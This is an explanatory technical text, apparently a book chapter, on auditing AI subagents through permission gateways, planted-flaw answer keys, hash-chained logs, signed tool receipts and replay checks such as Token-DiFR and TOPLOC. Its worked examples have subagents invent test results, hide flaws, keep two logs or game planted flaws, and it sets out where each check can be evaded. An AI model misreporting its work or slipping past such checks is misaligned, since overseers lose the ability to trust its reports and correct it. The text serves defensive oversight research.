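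Checking only the result can also miss a shortcut. Carlini had asked for a compiler written from scratch, but for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the compiler's output was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux's limit is 32. The compiler therefore calls GCC for that stage, which Carlini describes as cheating. Testing whether Linux starts would not reveal the use of GCC.

### Limiting what a subagent may do

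A correct result cannot show whether B also sent the source code to a stranger. Permissions make such conduct easier to check. If P allows B only to read the source files, an attempt to send an email is a fault, whether B misunderstood the job, obeyed a planted instruction or meant harm.

Separate permissions can still be dangerous together. An agent that may read confidential files and may also write to outside suppliers has everything it needs for a leak. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a permission system that covers such combinations. Each agent has a scope (R, T, D, X), where R is the set of resources it may use, T the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the combinations of actions it may not take. (Muruaga writes A for the action types, but A is already a subagent here.) When M delegates to B, the infrastructure combines M's scope with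 the scope for B's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, T₁ ∩ T₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

B gets only what both scopes permit, and every ban in either scope applies. Budgets, such as those for cost or irreversible actions, can also only shrink, and whatever M has already used counts against B's budget. Muruaga proves from these rules that a compromised subagent can never reach more than its parent could.

A gateway outside the model allows an action only if all six of these conditions hold:

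1. The agent has a verified identity in the chain of delegation.
2. The action is within the agent's scope and budget and completes no banned combination.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the rules.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
5. The gateway can record the action.
6. The action fits the purpose that the user declared at the start.

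A second theorem shows that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list of banned combinations includes, for every such outcome, at least one pair of action types that the outcome requires, and if the gateway considers one action at a time. When an agent requests the second action of a banned pair, the first is already in its history, so the gateway refuses.

Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so that the test did not depend on whether a model resisted manipulation. In 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks, the gateway cut the success rate of attempts to send out data or money from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to zero. It cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that manipulated things such as calendar entries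 from 90.5% to 12.1%. The gateway also stopped all 544 data-stealing attacks in a second benchmark, InjecAgent. But the theorem's guarantee depends on the list of bans, and when Muruaga removed a single pair from it, 39.9% of the InjecAgent attacks succeeded.

Some attacks need just one permitted action, and 60.4% of InjecAgent's 510 more direct attacks still worked. The gateway doesn't check the details of a permitted action, such as the account number on a payment. It also starts a new history with each session, so an attacker can read a file in one session and send it in the next.

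The checks take well under a millisecond, but they also block legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo combinations, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer of the users' tasks when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and 13.9 points fewer when nobody could. A refused action is therefore good evidence that an agent exceeded its permissions, but rather poor evidence that the agent can't be trusted. P should at least tell B what its permissions are, since otherwise an honest B will learn them by having its actions refused.

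### Planting flaws with known answers

P has neither a kernel nor a GCC to check B's security review against, but it can make a partial answer key by planting flaws in a copy of the code. If P plants 20 flaws and B finds 15, B has found 75% of the planted flaws. YARPGen similarly generates a test program together with the value that the program should print.

B missed 5 of 20, so its estimated miss rate is 25%. With so few flaws, that figure could be well off. Zhang and colleagues use the Wilson interval for small samples like this:

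(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.25, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the miss rate lies between about 11% and 47%. If P planted 200 flaws and B missed 50, the range would narrow to about 20–31%.

P can use this to estimate how many real flaws are still in the code. If B also reported six real flaws, and it finds three quarters of the flaws present, the code probably had about eight, of which B missed two. At the ends of the interval, the total would be about seven or eleven.

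This estimate assumes that B finds real flaws as often as planted ones, and it fails if B can tell them apart. The planted flaws may look like textbook examples, or the version history may show that somebody added them yesterday. B could then report all 20 planted flaws and none of the real ones. P would calculate a miss rate of zero, with an upper limit of 16%, when B's miss rate on real flaws was 100%. Even if B is honest, the estimate will be too low if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones.

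P could reintroduce flaws that the software's developers had fixed, remove the version history, and keep the list of these flaws where B can't read it. B's model may still have seen the fixes in training, and missing a flaw wouldn't prove that B is faulty.

### The release check, rewritten

P originally asked M to find out whether the new version could ship. The rewritten assignment gives each agent something definite to violate:

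| Agent | Instructions | Faults that P can now prove |
|---|---|---|
| A | Run all 412 tests on the version with this fingerprint. Change no files. Attach the test program's signed receipt. | No receipt, a receipt for another version, or a total that differs from the receipt |
| B | Open all sixty files. Attach the scanner's full output and mark each warning "flaw" or "false alarm", with a reason. Report every suspected flaw in your notes, including those you dismissed. Send nothing outside. | An unopened file, a deleted warning, a suspicion in the notes but not in the report, or an attempt to contact an outside address |
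| C | Acknowledge the job and reply within 30 minutes. For every component on the release list, name the licence and quote the clause on distribution. Approve only licences on P's list. "Unclear" is an acceptable answer. | A missing component, an invented quotation, or approval of an unlisted licence |
| M | Forward all three signed reports unchanged. Recommend release only if A reports no failures, B no flaws, and C no unapproved or unclear licences. | A missing report, or a recommendation that contradicts the reports |

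Giving out work in a form that can be checked makes each subagent more like a tool with well-defined inputs and outputs. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other that way. Several of the proofs depend on tool records and notes that the subagents can't alter.

P can detect A's invented result from the receipt and M's false summary from the forwarded reports. If C acknowledges the job and then goes silent, P can establish that C missed the deadline, though not why.

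P can still prove that B omitted a flaw only if B wrote the flaw down, and telling B to report everything in its notes gives it a reason to keep fewer notes. B can also give a plausible reason for dismissing a genuine warning as a false alarm, and P would need another competent reviewer to dispute the dismissal.

A's receipt doesn't show whether the 412 tests cover the behaviour that customers depend on. C can't approve or reject an unlisted component that somebody copied into the code. P's list of licences may also be wrong, in which case the company could have no right to distribute the software even if C followed every instruction.

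## Keeping a record that a subagent cannot rewrite

In the rewritten assignment, P can prove that B skipped a file only if B can't edit the record of the files it opened. A's test results and the reports that M forwards need the same protection. An ordinary log file doesn't protect them, because an agent that can add a line can usually change an old one. The owner of a PeerReview log can change old lines too, but the altered log will no longer match fingerprints that the owner has already signed and given to others.

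### Chaining the entries

Suppose for now that each agent keeps its own log and has its own signing key, as the computers in PeerReview do. In the design by Haeberlen and colleagues, entry number *k* consists of a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ (such as SEND or RECV, for a message sent or received) and the content cₖ. The agent also computes a hash for each entry:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. Each hash is computed partly from the previous one, so it depends on every entry so far. The chain starts from a fixed value that everybody knows.

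This chain alone proves little, because an agent could change an old entry and recompute all the later hashes. The agent therefore signs the pair (sₖ, hₖ) and gives the result, called an authenticator, to somebody else. This commits the agent to entry *k* and everything before it. In PeerReview, an authenticator took 156 bytes, however long the log was.

Suppose A runs the tests, sees three failures and tells M that all 412 passed. Later, A changes entry 2 of its log to fit the report and recomputes the hashes. (The hashes here are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

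| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Content after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RECV from M: "run all 412 tests" | 5a1c | The same | 5a1c |
| 2 | Test program's output: "409 passed, 3 failed" | e07b | "412 passed, 0 failed" | 19d4 |
| 3 | SEND to M: "412 passed" | 8f32 | The same | c6a0 |

A keeps the full log. M holds two of A's authenticators, one for entry 1 with the hash 5a1c, which A sent when it acknowledged the assignment, and one for entry 3 with the hash 8f32, which A sent with the report. An auditor asks A for all three entries and recomputes the hashes. Entry 1 gives 5a1c, which matches the authenticator. Entry 2 gives 19d4, but only A has anything to compare this with. Entry 3 gives c6a0, but A signed 8f32, so the check fails one entry after the change.

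M can work out by elimination that A changed entry 2, because entry 1 matches its authenticator and M has its own copy of the report in entry 3. M can't read the original text from the hashes. It could try all 413 possible test results until one reproduces 8f32, but that works only because there are so few possibilities and M knows the exact format.

An authenticator also says nothing about later entries. Until A gives out another one, it can rewrite whatever it has added since.

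### Making both sides log a message

A could also cheat earlier, by leaving a message out of its log or inventing one. PeerReview prevents this with a commitment protocol, in which the sender and the receiver each get proof that the other has logged the message. In the third run of the release check, where A truthfully reports three failures to M, it would work like this:

1. A adds a SEND entry with the message "3 failed" and M's name. It sends M the message together with the previous hash in A's log, the new sequence number and A's signature on the new entry's number and hash.
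2. M recomputes the new entry's hash and checks the signature. If the signature is invalid, M discards the message.
3. M adds a RECV entry with the message, A's name and A's sequence number. It returns an acknowledgement with the previous hash in M's own log, its sequence number and its signature.
4. A checks M's signature in the same way. If no valid acknowledgement arrives, A sends a challenge to M's witnesses.

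A signed only a number and a hash, so M needs the previous hash to recompute the signed one and confirm that it covers this message and no other.

When M later tells P "all passed", it can't claim that A never reported the failures, since a log without A's message wouldn't match the authenticator that A holds. M also can't invent a message in which A reports success, because a RECV entry counts only if it includes a matching authenticator from the sender.

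If M refuses to acknowledge A's message, the witnesses will suspect M, and correct computers can stop dealing with M until it responds. The protocol fails if A and M collude, since they can both leave out a message that only they have seen.

### Catching an agent that keeps two logs

An agent that equivocates can keep a separate log for each party it deals with. The storage server that granted 13 units when it had 10 could show each of its two clients a log containing only that client's grant. Both logs would be properly chained, and neither would show a fault.

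PeerReview's consistency protocol requires clients to forward a server's authenticators to that server's witnesses. Periodically, each witness takes the authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and asks the server for every log entry in that range. The entries must form a single chain that contains the hash from every authenticator.

Suppose the server's two logs are the same up to entry 14 and then split. If both grants are entry 15, their authenticators have the same number but different hashes, which proves the fault at once. If one grant is entry 15 in its log and the other is entry 17, the server has to produce a chain leading from the first to the second, which it can't do because they are on different branches. If it doesn't answer, the witnesses suspect it.

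A client colluding with the server could withhold the server's authenticators. The witnesses therefore search each log they audit for authenticators from other computers and pass them to those computers' witnesses. This closes the loophole, but the number of messages grows with the product of the sizes of the two witness groups.

In the release check, A, B and C talk only to M. If M tells B that the release is version 2.1 and C that it is version 2.2, neither will notice. Something has to collect the messages M sent to each of them, and the harness is the obvious candidate.

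### Who should write the record

Haeberlen and colleagues could let each computer write its own log because they were mainly interested in messages, and every message has another party who can contradict a false entry. But most of a subagent's work is tool calls, and if B writes its own log and falsely adds "opened payments.py", no other agent can contradict it.

| Who writes the record | What P can check | Who could still falsify it |
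|---|---|---|
| The subagent | Messages exchanged with correct agents | The subagent, about its own tool calls |
| The harness | Every message and tool call that passes through it | Anyone who controls the harness or its storage |
| The tool or service that acted | What the service received and returned | The service |
| Trusted hardware | Which machine sent a message, and in what order | The hardware's makers |

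In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) have the harness keep the record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness adds a hash-chained record whenever information moves, for example from a web page into the model's context or from a parent to a subagent. A delegation record contains the task, the sources of the information passed down, the permissions granted and the result returned. It takes a median of 15 microseconds to write and occupies 530 bytes.

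Shah and Kathrotia tested these records on 240 scripted runs, half of them with a planted fault such as a subagent exceeding its permissions. Checks on the full records detected 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms, compared with 16.7% from a log of tool calls alone. The records were designed with these kinds of fault in mind, so the result probably overstates how well they work, but it does suggest that a parent agent needs more than a list of tool calls to detect faults.

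*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses harness records to check a model's claims as it makes them. The harness runs each tool and creates a receipt with the tool's name, fingerprints of its input and output, the number of results and some key facts. It authenticates the receipt with a secret key that the model doesn't have. If the model reports five emails and the receipt lists three, a program can flag the mismatch.

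In 1,800 constructed scenarios, two thirds of them with a planted error, the program caught 94.2% of the invented tool calls and 87.6% of the wrong counts, and it raised false alarms in 4% of the clean scenarios. The check took less than 15 milliseconds per response. However, Basu's receipts aren't evidence in the strict sense, because the same secret key creates and verifies them, so anyone able to check a receipt could also have forged it.

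*Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses public-key signatures for its tool receipts, which avoids this problem. It also provides no function for signing the model's own prose, so that nobody mistakes a subagent's account of a tool call for the tool's output.

### The harness as a trusted intermediary

Before describing PeerReview, Haeberlen and colleagues sketch a simpler system in which every message goes through a trusted intermediary. All correct computers then see the same messages in the same order, so no computer can keep two logs or deny having received a message. They call the assumption of a trusted intermediary "unrealistic", since they were designing for the internet, where none exists.

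A company that runs its own agents often has a record in its harness that subagents cannot rewrite. If the harness keeps a copy of every message, P doesn't need the commitment and consistency protocols to establish what A told M.

This works only if the agents can't get around the harness or alter its records. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem shared notes through a common database, and a harness that logged only messages between parents and subagents would miss such notes. Shah and Kathrotia leave unlogged side channels as an open problem and don't try to defend against a compromised harness. That second gap matters because, in Dai and colleagues' experiments, a false record written by the harness still passed its hash checks.

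A harness can also lose records by accident. If a crash wipes out the newest entries of a hash chain, the remaining entries still verify because the links between them are intact. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies this problem in a service that decides whether each tool call may go ahead. The service writes its decision to disk before answering, and if it can't write, it returns an error instead of a decision. Shaw ran it 70 times with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, full disks and network failures, and compared its log with the clients' own records of about 156,000 requests. The log contained every decision that a client had received.

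For comparison, Shaw let the database confirm entries before they were safely on disk. In five runs with a crash, the database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one per run. Every chain still passed verification, and only the clients' records revealed the loss.

Writing first limits throughput because each entry needs the hash of the one before, so the service must add entries to a chain one at a time. On Shaw's laptop, a single chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second, with 99% of answers returned within half a second. A thousand agents sharing one chain could easily have to queue. Four separate chains together handled about 3.1 times as many decisions as one, so giving each branch of the tree its own chain would help.

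### When the agents belong to different organisations

Suppose C belongs to an outside firm that specialises in licences and runs its own harness. P's company can't see inside that harness, and the firm could rewrite its log before handing it over. The log would show no sign of the change if nobody outside the firm held an authenticator for it.

The two companies are now in the situation PeerReview was designed for. Their harnesses can exchange authenticators with every message, so neither company can later deny or alter what passed between them. They could also give authenticators to each other's auditors. But P's company would still have to trust the firm's account of what C did between receiving the assignment and sending the report.

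Signed receipts from the services that C used can fill part of this gap. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a protocol called Sello that produces them. When an agent calls a service, it presents an authorization token containing its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log that independent witnesses also sign. Neither the agent nor the company running it holds the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt.

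Creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, and checking one took about 0.28, excluding the time to send it to the public log. The owner still can't be sure they have every receipt. If a log returns only ten of twenty receipts, those ten still pass every check, and an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. A service can also collude with the agent's operator. The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to join, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

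Model providers can also sign some model output. Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that its own servers can recognise it when a developer sends it back. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that this kind of signing doesn't prove to third parties where the text came from.

### Trusted hardware

If P can't trust the software on a machine, a small piece of trusted hardware can at least stop the machine from equivocating. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) builds this protection into a network card. For each outgoing message, the card computes a code from the message, the card's identity, a secret key and a counter, then advances the counter. The receiving card recomputes the code and accepts the message only if the codes match and the counter has the next expected value.

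To send a message to several parties, a machine gets one such code and sends everyone an identical copy. If it sends one of them a different version, that version gets a different number. The machine's software can't reset the counter or read the key, even if an attacker controls that software.

Giantsidi and colleagues rebuilt PeerReview on these cards. Because the hardware prevents equivocation, their version doesn't need the resource-intensive exchange of authenticators among all the witnesses. They also used an automated prover to verify the card's protocols. Users must still trust the manufacturer, the supply chain and the company that supplies the card's internal design. A compromised harness can also still send the same false information to everyone.

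Hardware can protect the log as well as the messages. *Right to History* (2026) describes a small program on the owner's machine that records what agents do and protects the record from untrusted agents. Running the program inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor that the rest of the system can't read or change, would also protect the record from attackers who have privileged control of the machine.

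### How auditable current systems are

Nian and colleagues argue in *Auditable Agents* that most of today's agent systems couldn't support a proper audit. They grade records on a four-level scale: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. An outsider can verify a record without relying on the system that produced it only if the record is signed. Signing an old log protects it only from then on, since somebody may have changed it before then.

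Their evidence comes from three studies. In the first, they used a program to scan the source code of six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, for security problems. The program reported 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

Nian and colleagues reason that a system with such basic gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible but indirect, because the scan didn't measure log quality. The count may also be too high. When they scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the program, automatic sorting classed 615 of the 680 raw findings as likely false alarms.

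The second study tested whether checking and recording every tool call would slow agents down too much. A program called Aegis intercepted each call before it ran, searched its arguments for signs of danger, and then allowed it, blocked it or held it for a person to review. It kept a signed, hash-chained record of each decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by at most 23.1 milliseconds. Few users would notice this, since a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The records identify the agent that made a call but only part of the chain of delegation above it.

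The third study, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), examines what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone and only the agents' text remains. While an agent writes, its software slightly shifts the next-token probabilities in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key. An auditor who has all the keys moves a window along the finished text, scores the text inside it for each agent's pattern, and looks for the points where the best match changes.

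With teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of the tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarking schemes, adapted for the purpose, achieved 74–84%, so having any hidden mark at all provides much of the benefit. Language models guessing from unmarked text which agent wrote what achieved at most 32%.

The researchers also removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed team projects and tried to identify the agent responsible for each failure. Depending on the procedure, they succeeded in 22–24% of cases with the hidden marks and in 0–4% without them. With the names intact, they succeeded in 33–54%. The marks therefore restore a useful part of the lost accuracy, but an auditor relying on them would still usually blame the wrong agent.

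The method also assumes that agents are honest and apply their marks properly, and heavy rewriting removes the marks. If M puts A's report into its own words, the text that reaches P will contain M's mark instead of A's. The method is therefore more useful when records are lost by accident than when an agent has something to hide.

The researchers developed all three tools themselves, and they haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

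### What a perfect log leaves open

A logged statement can be false, just as a signed one can. If A invents its test results, the false report goes into the log like any other entry, with a correct hash and M's acknowledgement.

Receipts from tools can still support false claims if the tools make mistakes. In Basu's tests, 98.7% of the claims in responses marked "fully verified" were correct, and for most of the incorrect ones, the tool had returned wrong data. A test program could likewise issue a valid receipt for faulty tests.

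An "allowed" entry in a log also doesn't prove that the action happened. Shaw's log contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client had stopped waiting. An auditor who counted every "allowed" entry as a completed action would have included some that never happened. To find out which actions happened, the auditor also needs a record from the program that carries them out.

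Finally, a log may lack the detail needed to answer a question. Nian and colleagues point out that if every entry omits a field a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent broke the rule. P's list of the files B opened might be complete and impossible to forge, but if it omits which version of each file B read, P can't tell whether B reviewed the code that is about to ship.

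## Auditing a subagent by replaying its work

If a log contains every input to a piece of work, including the exact version of each file, an auditor can replay the work, as a PeerReview witness does, and compare the results. With ordinary software, a single mismatch proves a fault. Replaying a subagent usually gives only statistical evidence, because language models are rarely deterministic. It also requires access that a parent agent may not have.

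### How PeerReview replays a log

A witness in Haeberlen and colleagues' system audits a computer in four steps:

1. It obtains the log entries added since its last audit and checks them against the computer's latest authenticator.
2. It starts a reference copy of the software and loads a recent snapshot, which is a saved record of the software's entire state at one point in the log.
3. It feeds the reference copy all the inputs logged after that point, in order.
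4. It compares the reference copy's outputs with the logged ones.

In the storage server example, the server has ten free units, and its log contains a request for eight units, a request for five, and a grant in reply to each. Given the same two requests, the reference copy grants the first and keeps the second client waiting. The server's second grant doesn't appear in the replay, so the server is faulty. The witness can give the authenticator and that part of the log to others, who can repeat the replay and get the same result.

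The reference copy also defines correct behaviour, so the designers do not have to write a formal specification. However, any bug in the reference copy then counts as correct.

### Replaying a whole machine

Developers have to modify a program's source code before PeerReview can audit it. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) removes this requirement by running unmodified software inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated by another program. That program, the monitor, records everything that could make two runs differ, such as hardware interrupts. It notes the exact point in the software's execution where each interrupt arrived, because clock time isn't precise enough. It doesn't need to record what the software reads from its disk, because the auditor has the same disk image.

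A test of this method used Counterstrike, an online shooting game, and 26 cheats downloaded from the internet. All 26 would make a replay fail. A skilled cheater might be able to rebuild 22 of them to avoid detection, for example by running an aiming program on a separate machine that feeds fake mouse movements into the game. The other four, such as unlimited ammunition, would make a replay fail however they were built, because no correct run of the game lets a player fire after running out. The system lowered the game's frame rate by 13%, and the compressed log grew by about 148 MB per hour.

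Replay doesn't detect the external aiming program because, as with the faulty weather station, it can't check whether an input from the outside world is genuine.

### Four obstacles with language models

Tools are the easiest obstacle to deal with. A repeated web search may return different results, and rerunning a command could send a second email. An auditor can treat tool results as the monitor treats interrupts, by feeding the recorded results back at the same point. The replay then can't show whether those results were genuine, so P still needs the test program's signed receipt.

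Random sampling is the second obstacle. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The software then picks a token at random, favouring those with high scores, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can repeat the choices.

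If a computer reveals its random seed, others can predict its future choices, and if it picks its own seeds, it can look for one that gives the results it wants. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) studied this problem for PeerReview. In CSAR, the computer can't pick its own starting value, and it derives each later value with a secret key. Anyone can work backwards from a later value to check the earlier ones, but only the key holder can compute the next one. Generating a value took less than 20 microseconds, and checking one took less than 10.

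With a subagent, the greater danger is letting the provider choose the seed. A dishonest provider could run B with different seeds until B reported no flaws, and a replay with the final seed would match. P can prevent this by choosing the seed when it assigns the work.

Even with a fixed seed, rounding differences can change the output. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order inside a graphics processor (GPU) depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling.

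These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same input through a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different outputs. Special software can make repeated runs identical on fixed hardware, but the auditor may have different hardware from the provider.

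The last obstacle is that many companies keep their models' weights secret. These are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so an outside auditor has no reference copy. Cryptographic proofs can confirm a computation without repeating it, but they are far too slow. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that one such system would need about 23 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model.

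### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR method tolerates small numerical differences. It applies to a common sampling procedure in which the software computes a value for each token *i*,

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

and outputs the token with the highest value. Here ℓᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number generated from the seed. The verifier uses its own copy of the model and the same seed to compute these values, and then scores the token that the provider reported:

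δ = (highest z) − (z of the reported token)

Suppose the verifier gets 7.31 for "passed", 7.29 for "completed" and 4.10 for "failed". If the provider's text has "passed" at this point, the score is 0. If it has "completed", the score is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it has "failed", the score is 3.21, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The verifier caps very high scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from trusted runs.

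The verifier reads the provider's whole text in one pass instead of writing its own, and scores each token given the provider's earlier tokens. A harmless difference at one token therefore doesn't affect the comparison of later tokens. Models typically process text three to five times faster this way than they write it, and the provider does no extra work.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, generating about a million tokens per configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest providers and the verifier. The table gives their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. The scores measure how well the method separates honest from altered runs when at most 1% of honest batches may cause a false alarm. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5.

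| What the provider changed | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits each | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed the model's working memory to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Compressing the weights makes a model cheaper to run, so the second row is the most relevant to a provider that secretly saves money by lowering quality. Detection takes many tokens because a slightly altered model still chooses the same token most of the time. The method missed the temperature change because the honest runs came from different hardware and varied too much. When the provider and verifier used matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change.

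An agent's full transcript can run to thousands of tokens, so P could use this method to check which model B ran on. The method is less useful for detecting a small edit, because changing "3 failed" to "all passed" after A's model had written its report would hardly move the average.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried a score that keeps only the largest gaps. It detected a simulated bug affecting 1% of tokens, but only when it had 10,000 tokens to examine. A single odd token doesn't prove an edit, because when Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on a different hardware setup from the verifier's, the verifier's sampling settings would have excluded roughly one honest token in 900. If the provider signed the text as it left the model, the signature would reveal any edit directly.

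Token-DiFR requires the weights, the seed and the details of the sampling procedure. If the weights are secret, only the company that owns the model can run the check, and P has to trust the result. Companies have their own reasons to run such checks, such as finding bugs. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that nobody found for weeks. It prevented likely tokens from being chosen, so Claude sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters.

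At temperature zero the seed doesn't matter, so anybody with the weights can test a public service. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Two had scores consistent with the numerical precision they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A mismatch therefore shows that the configuration differs but doesn't show that anybody cheated. A dishonest provider could also pass the test by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

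### Fingerprints of a model's internal state

A verifier can learn more from each token if the provider also sends some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an output. Full activations take too much space, so Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, compresses them. After every 32 new tokens, it takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, because rounding affects large values least. It then finds a polynomial that passes through 128 points, each made from a value and its position, and stores the coefficients. The coefficients take 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the full activations of 32 tokens.

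The verifier runs the claimed model on the claimed prompt and output and compares the resulting activations with the stored ones. Computers store each activation in a form similar to scientific notation, with an exponent for the size and a mantissa for the digits. TOPLOC rejects the output if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match.

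Across honest runs on different GPUs and with different software, at most 28 exponents differed. When Ong and colleagues secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 differed, and when they used a different model, at least 125 did. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, which covered four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Creating the fingerprints took 0.26 milliseconds per token. P could use TOPLOC to find out whether an outside firm had added instructions to C's prompt. However, Ong and colleagues warn that minor changes to a prompt, or slight retraining of the model, are much harder to detect.

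Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides know. The verifier then measures the distance between the two sides' compressed activations. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly at a false alarm rate of 1%, whereas Token-DiFR needed about 1,000. Activation-DiFR also sent 25–75% less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy.

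However, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that activation fingerprints show that a text is consistent with the model's computation, but not that the model chose the text. A provider could write "all 412 tests passed" by hand, feed it to the correct model and send the resulting fingerprints, which would be valid. This would save no money, since the provider still has to run the correct model, but a provider that wants to forge a report may do it anyway. Token-DiFR checks the choice of tokens, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where P needs the most confidence.

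### Identifying a model through its API

Often P can only send a model prompts and read the answers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models from their answers to questions such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each is biased towards different answers. In 30 tries in English, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

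Bruckner put ten such tasks in four languages to 165 models, usually 30 times each. To compare a service with a trusted copy of the model, the auditor takes the share *pᵢ* of the service's answers that were *i* and the corresponding share *qᵢ* for the trusted copy. With *mᵢ* as the average of the two, the distance for one task is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

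The distance between two sets of answers is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they have no answer in common. Averaged over all the tasks, the median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models' answers.

With all 40 combinations of task and language, the auditor can set the threshold so that 7.3% of genuine models fail and the same share of impostors pass. A cheaper audit with 16 combinations takes 240 one-word answers, costs a few cents at most, and has an error rate of 9.5%. This smaller audit is good enough to decide which subagents to look at more closely, but too unreliable to prove that a model was substituted.

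The same model can also behave differently at different providers. In ten of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, the two versions differed more than some pairs of distinct models do. Bruckner notes that updated weights or authorised compression could explain this. The method needs a trusted copy of the model to compare with. Bruckner also excluded models that always reason before answering.

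Questioning a model also tests a service rather than a particular piece of work. If the harness gives deeper subagents a cheaper model, P will learn nothing about it by questioning the main agent's model. P would have to send the questions by the same route as B's assignment, mixed in with ordinary work so that a dishonest provider couldn't easily recognise them.

### Settling a dispute between two workers

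Replaying a long job in full can take as much computation as the original run. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a method called refereed delegation, which avoids most of this computation by giving the same job to several workers. If the workers agree, the client accepts their answer. If they disagree, the client finds a single step on which they disagree and checks only that step. The client gets the correct answer as long as at least one worker is honest.

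Suppose two workers run the same 1,024-step program and get different results. Each has saved a hash of the program's complete state after every step, so P can use bisection to find a step where they diverged. P first compares the hashes after step 512. If they match, the workers diverged in the second half, and otherwise they diverged in the first. P then compares the hashes in the middle of that half, and keeps halving the range until one step remains. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, it takes ten comparisons to find a step that both workers started in the same state but finished in different states.

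If the workers first differ at step 700, for example, P compares their hashes after steps 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699, in that order. The hashes match at the steps before 700 and differ at the rest, so P carries out step 700 itself to see which worker got it wrong. A job with a million steps would take about twenty comparisons.

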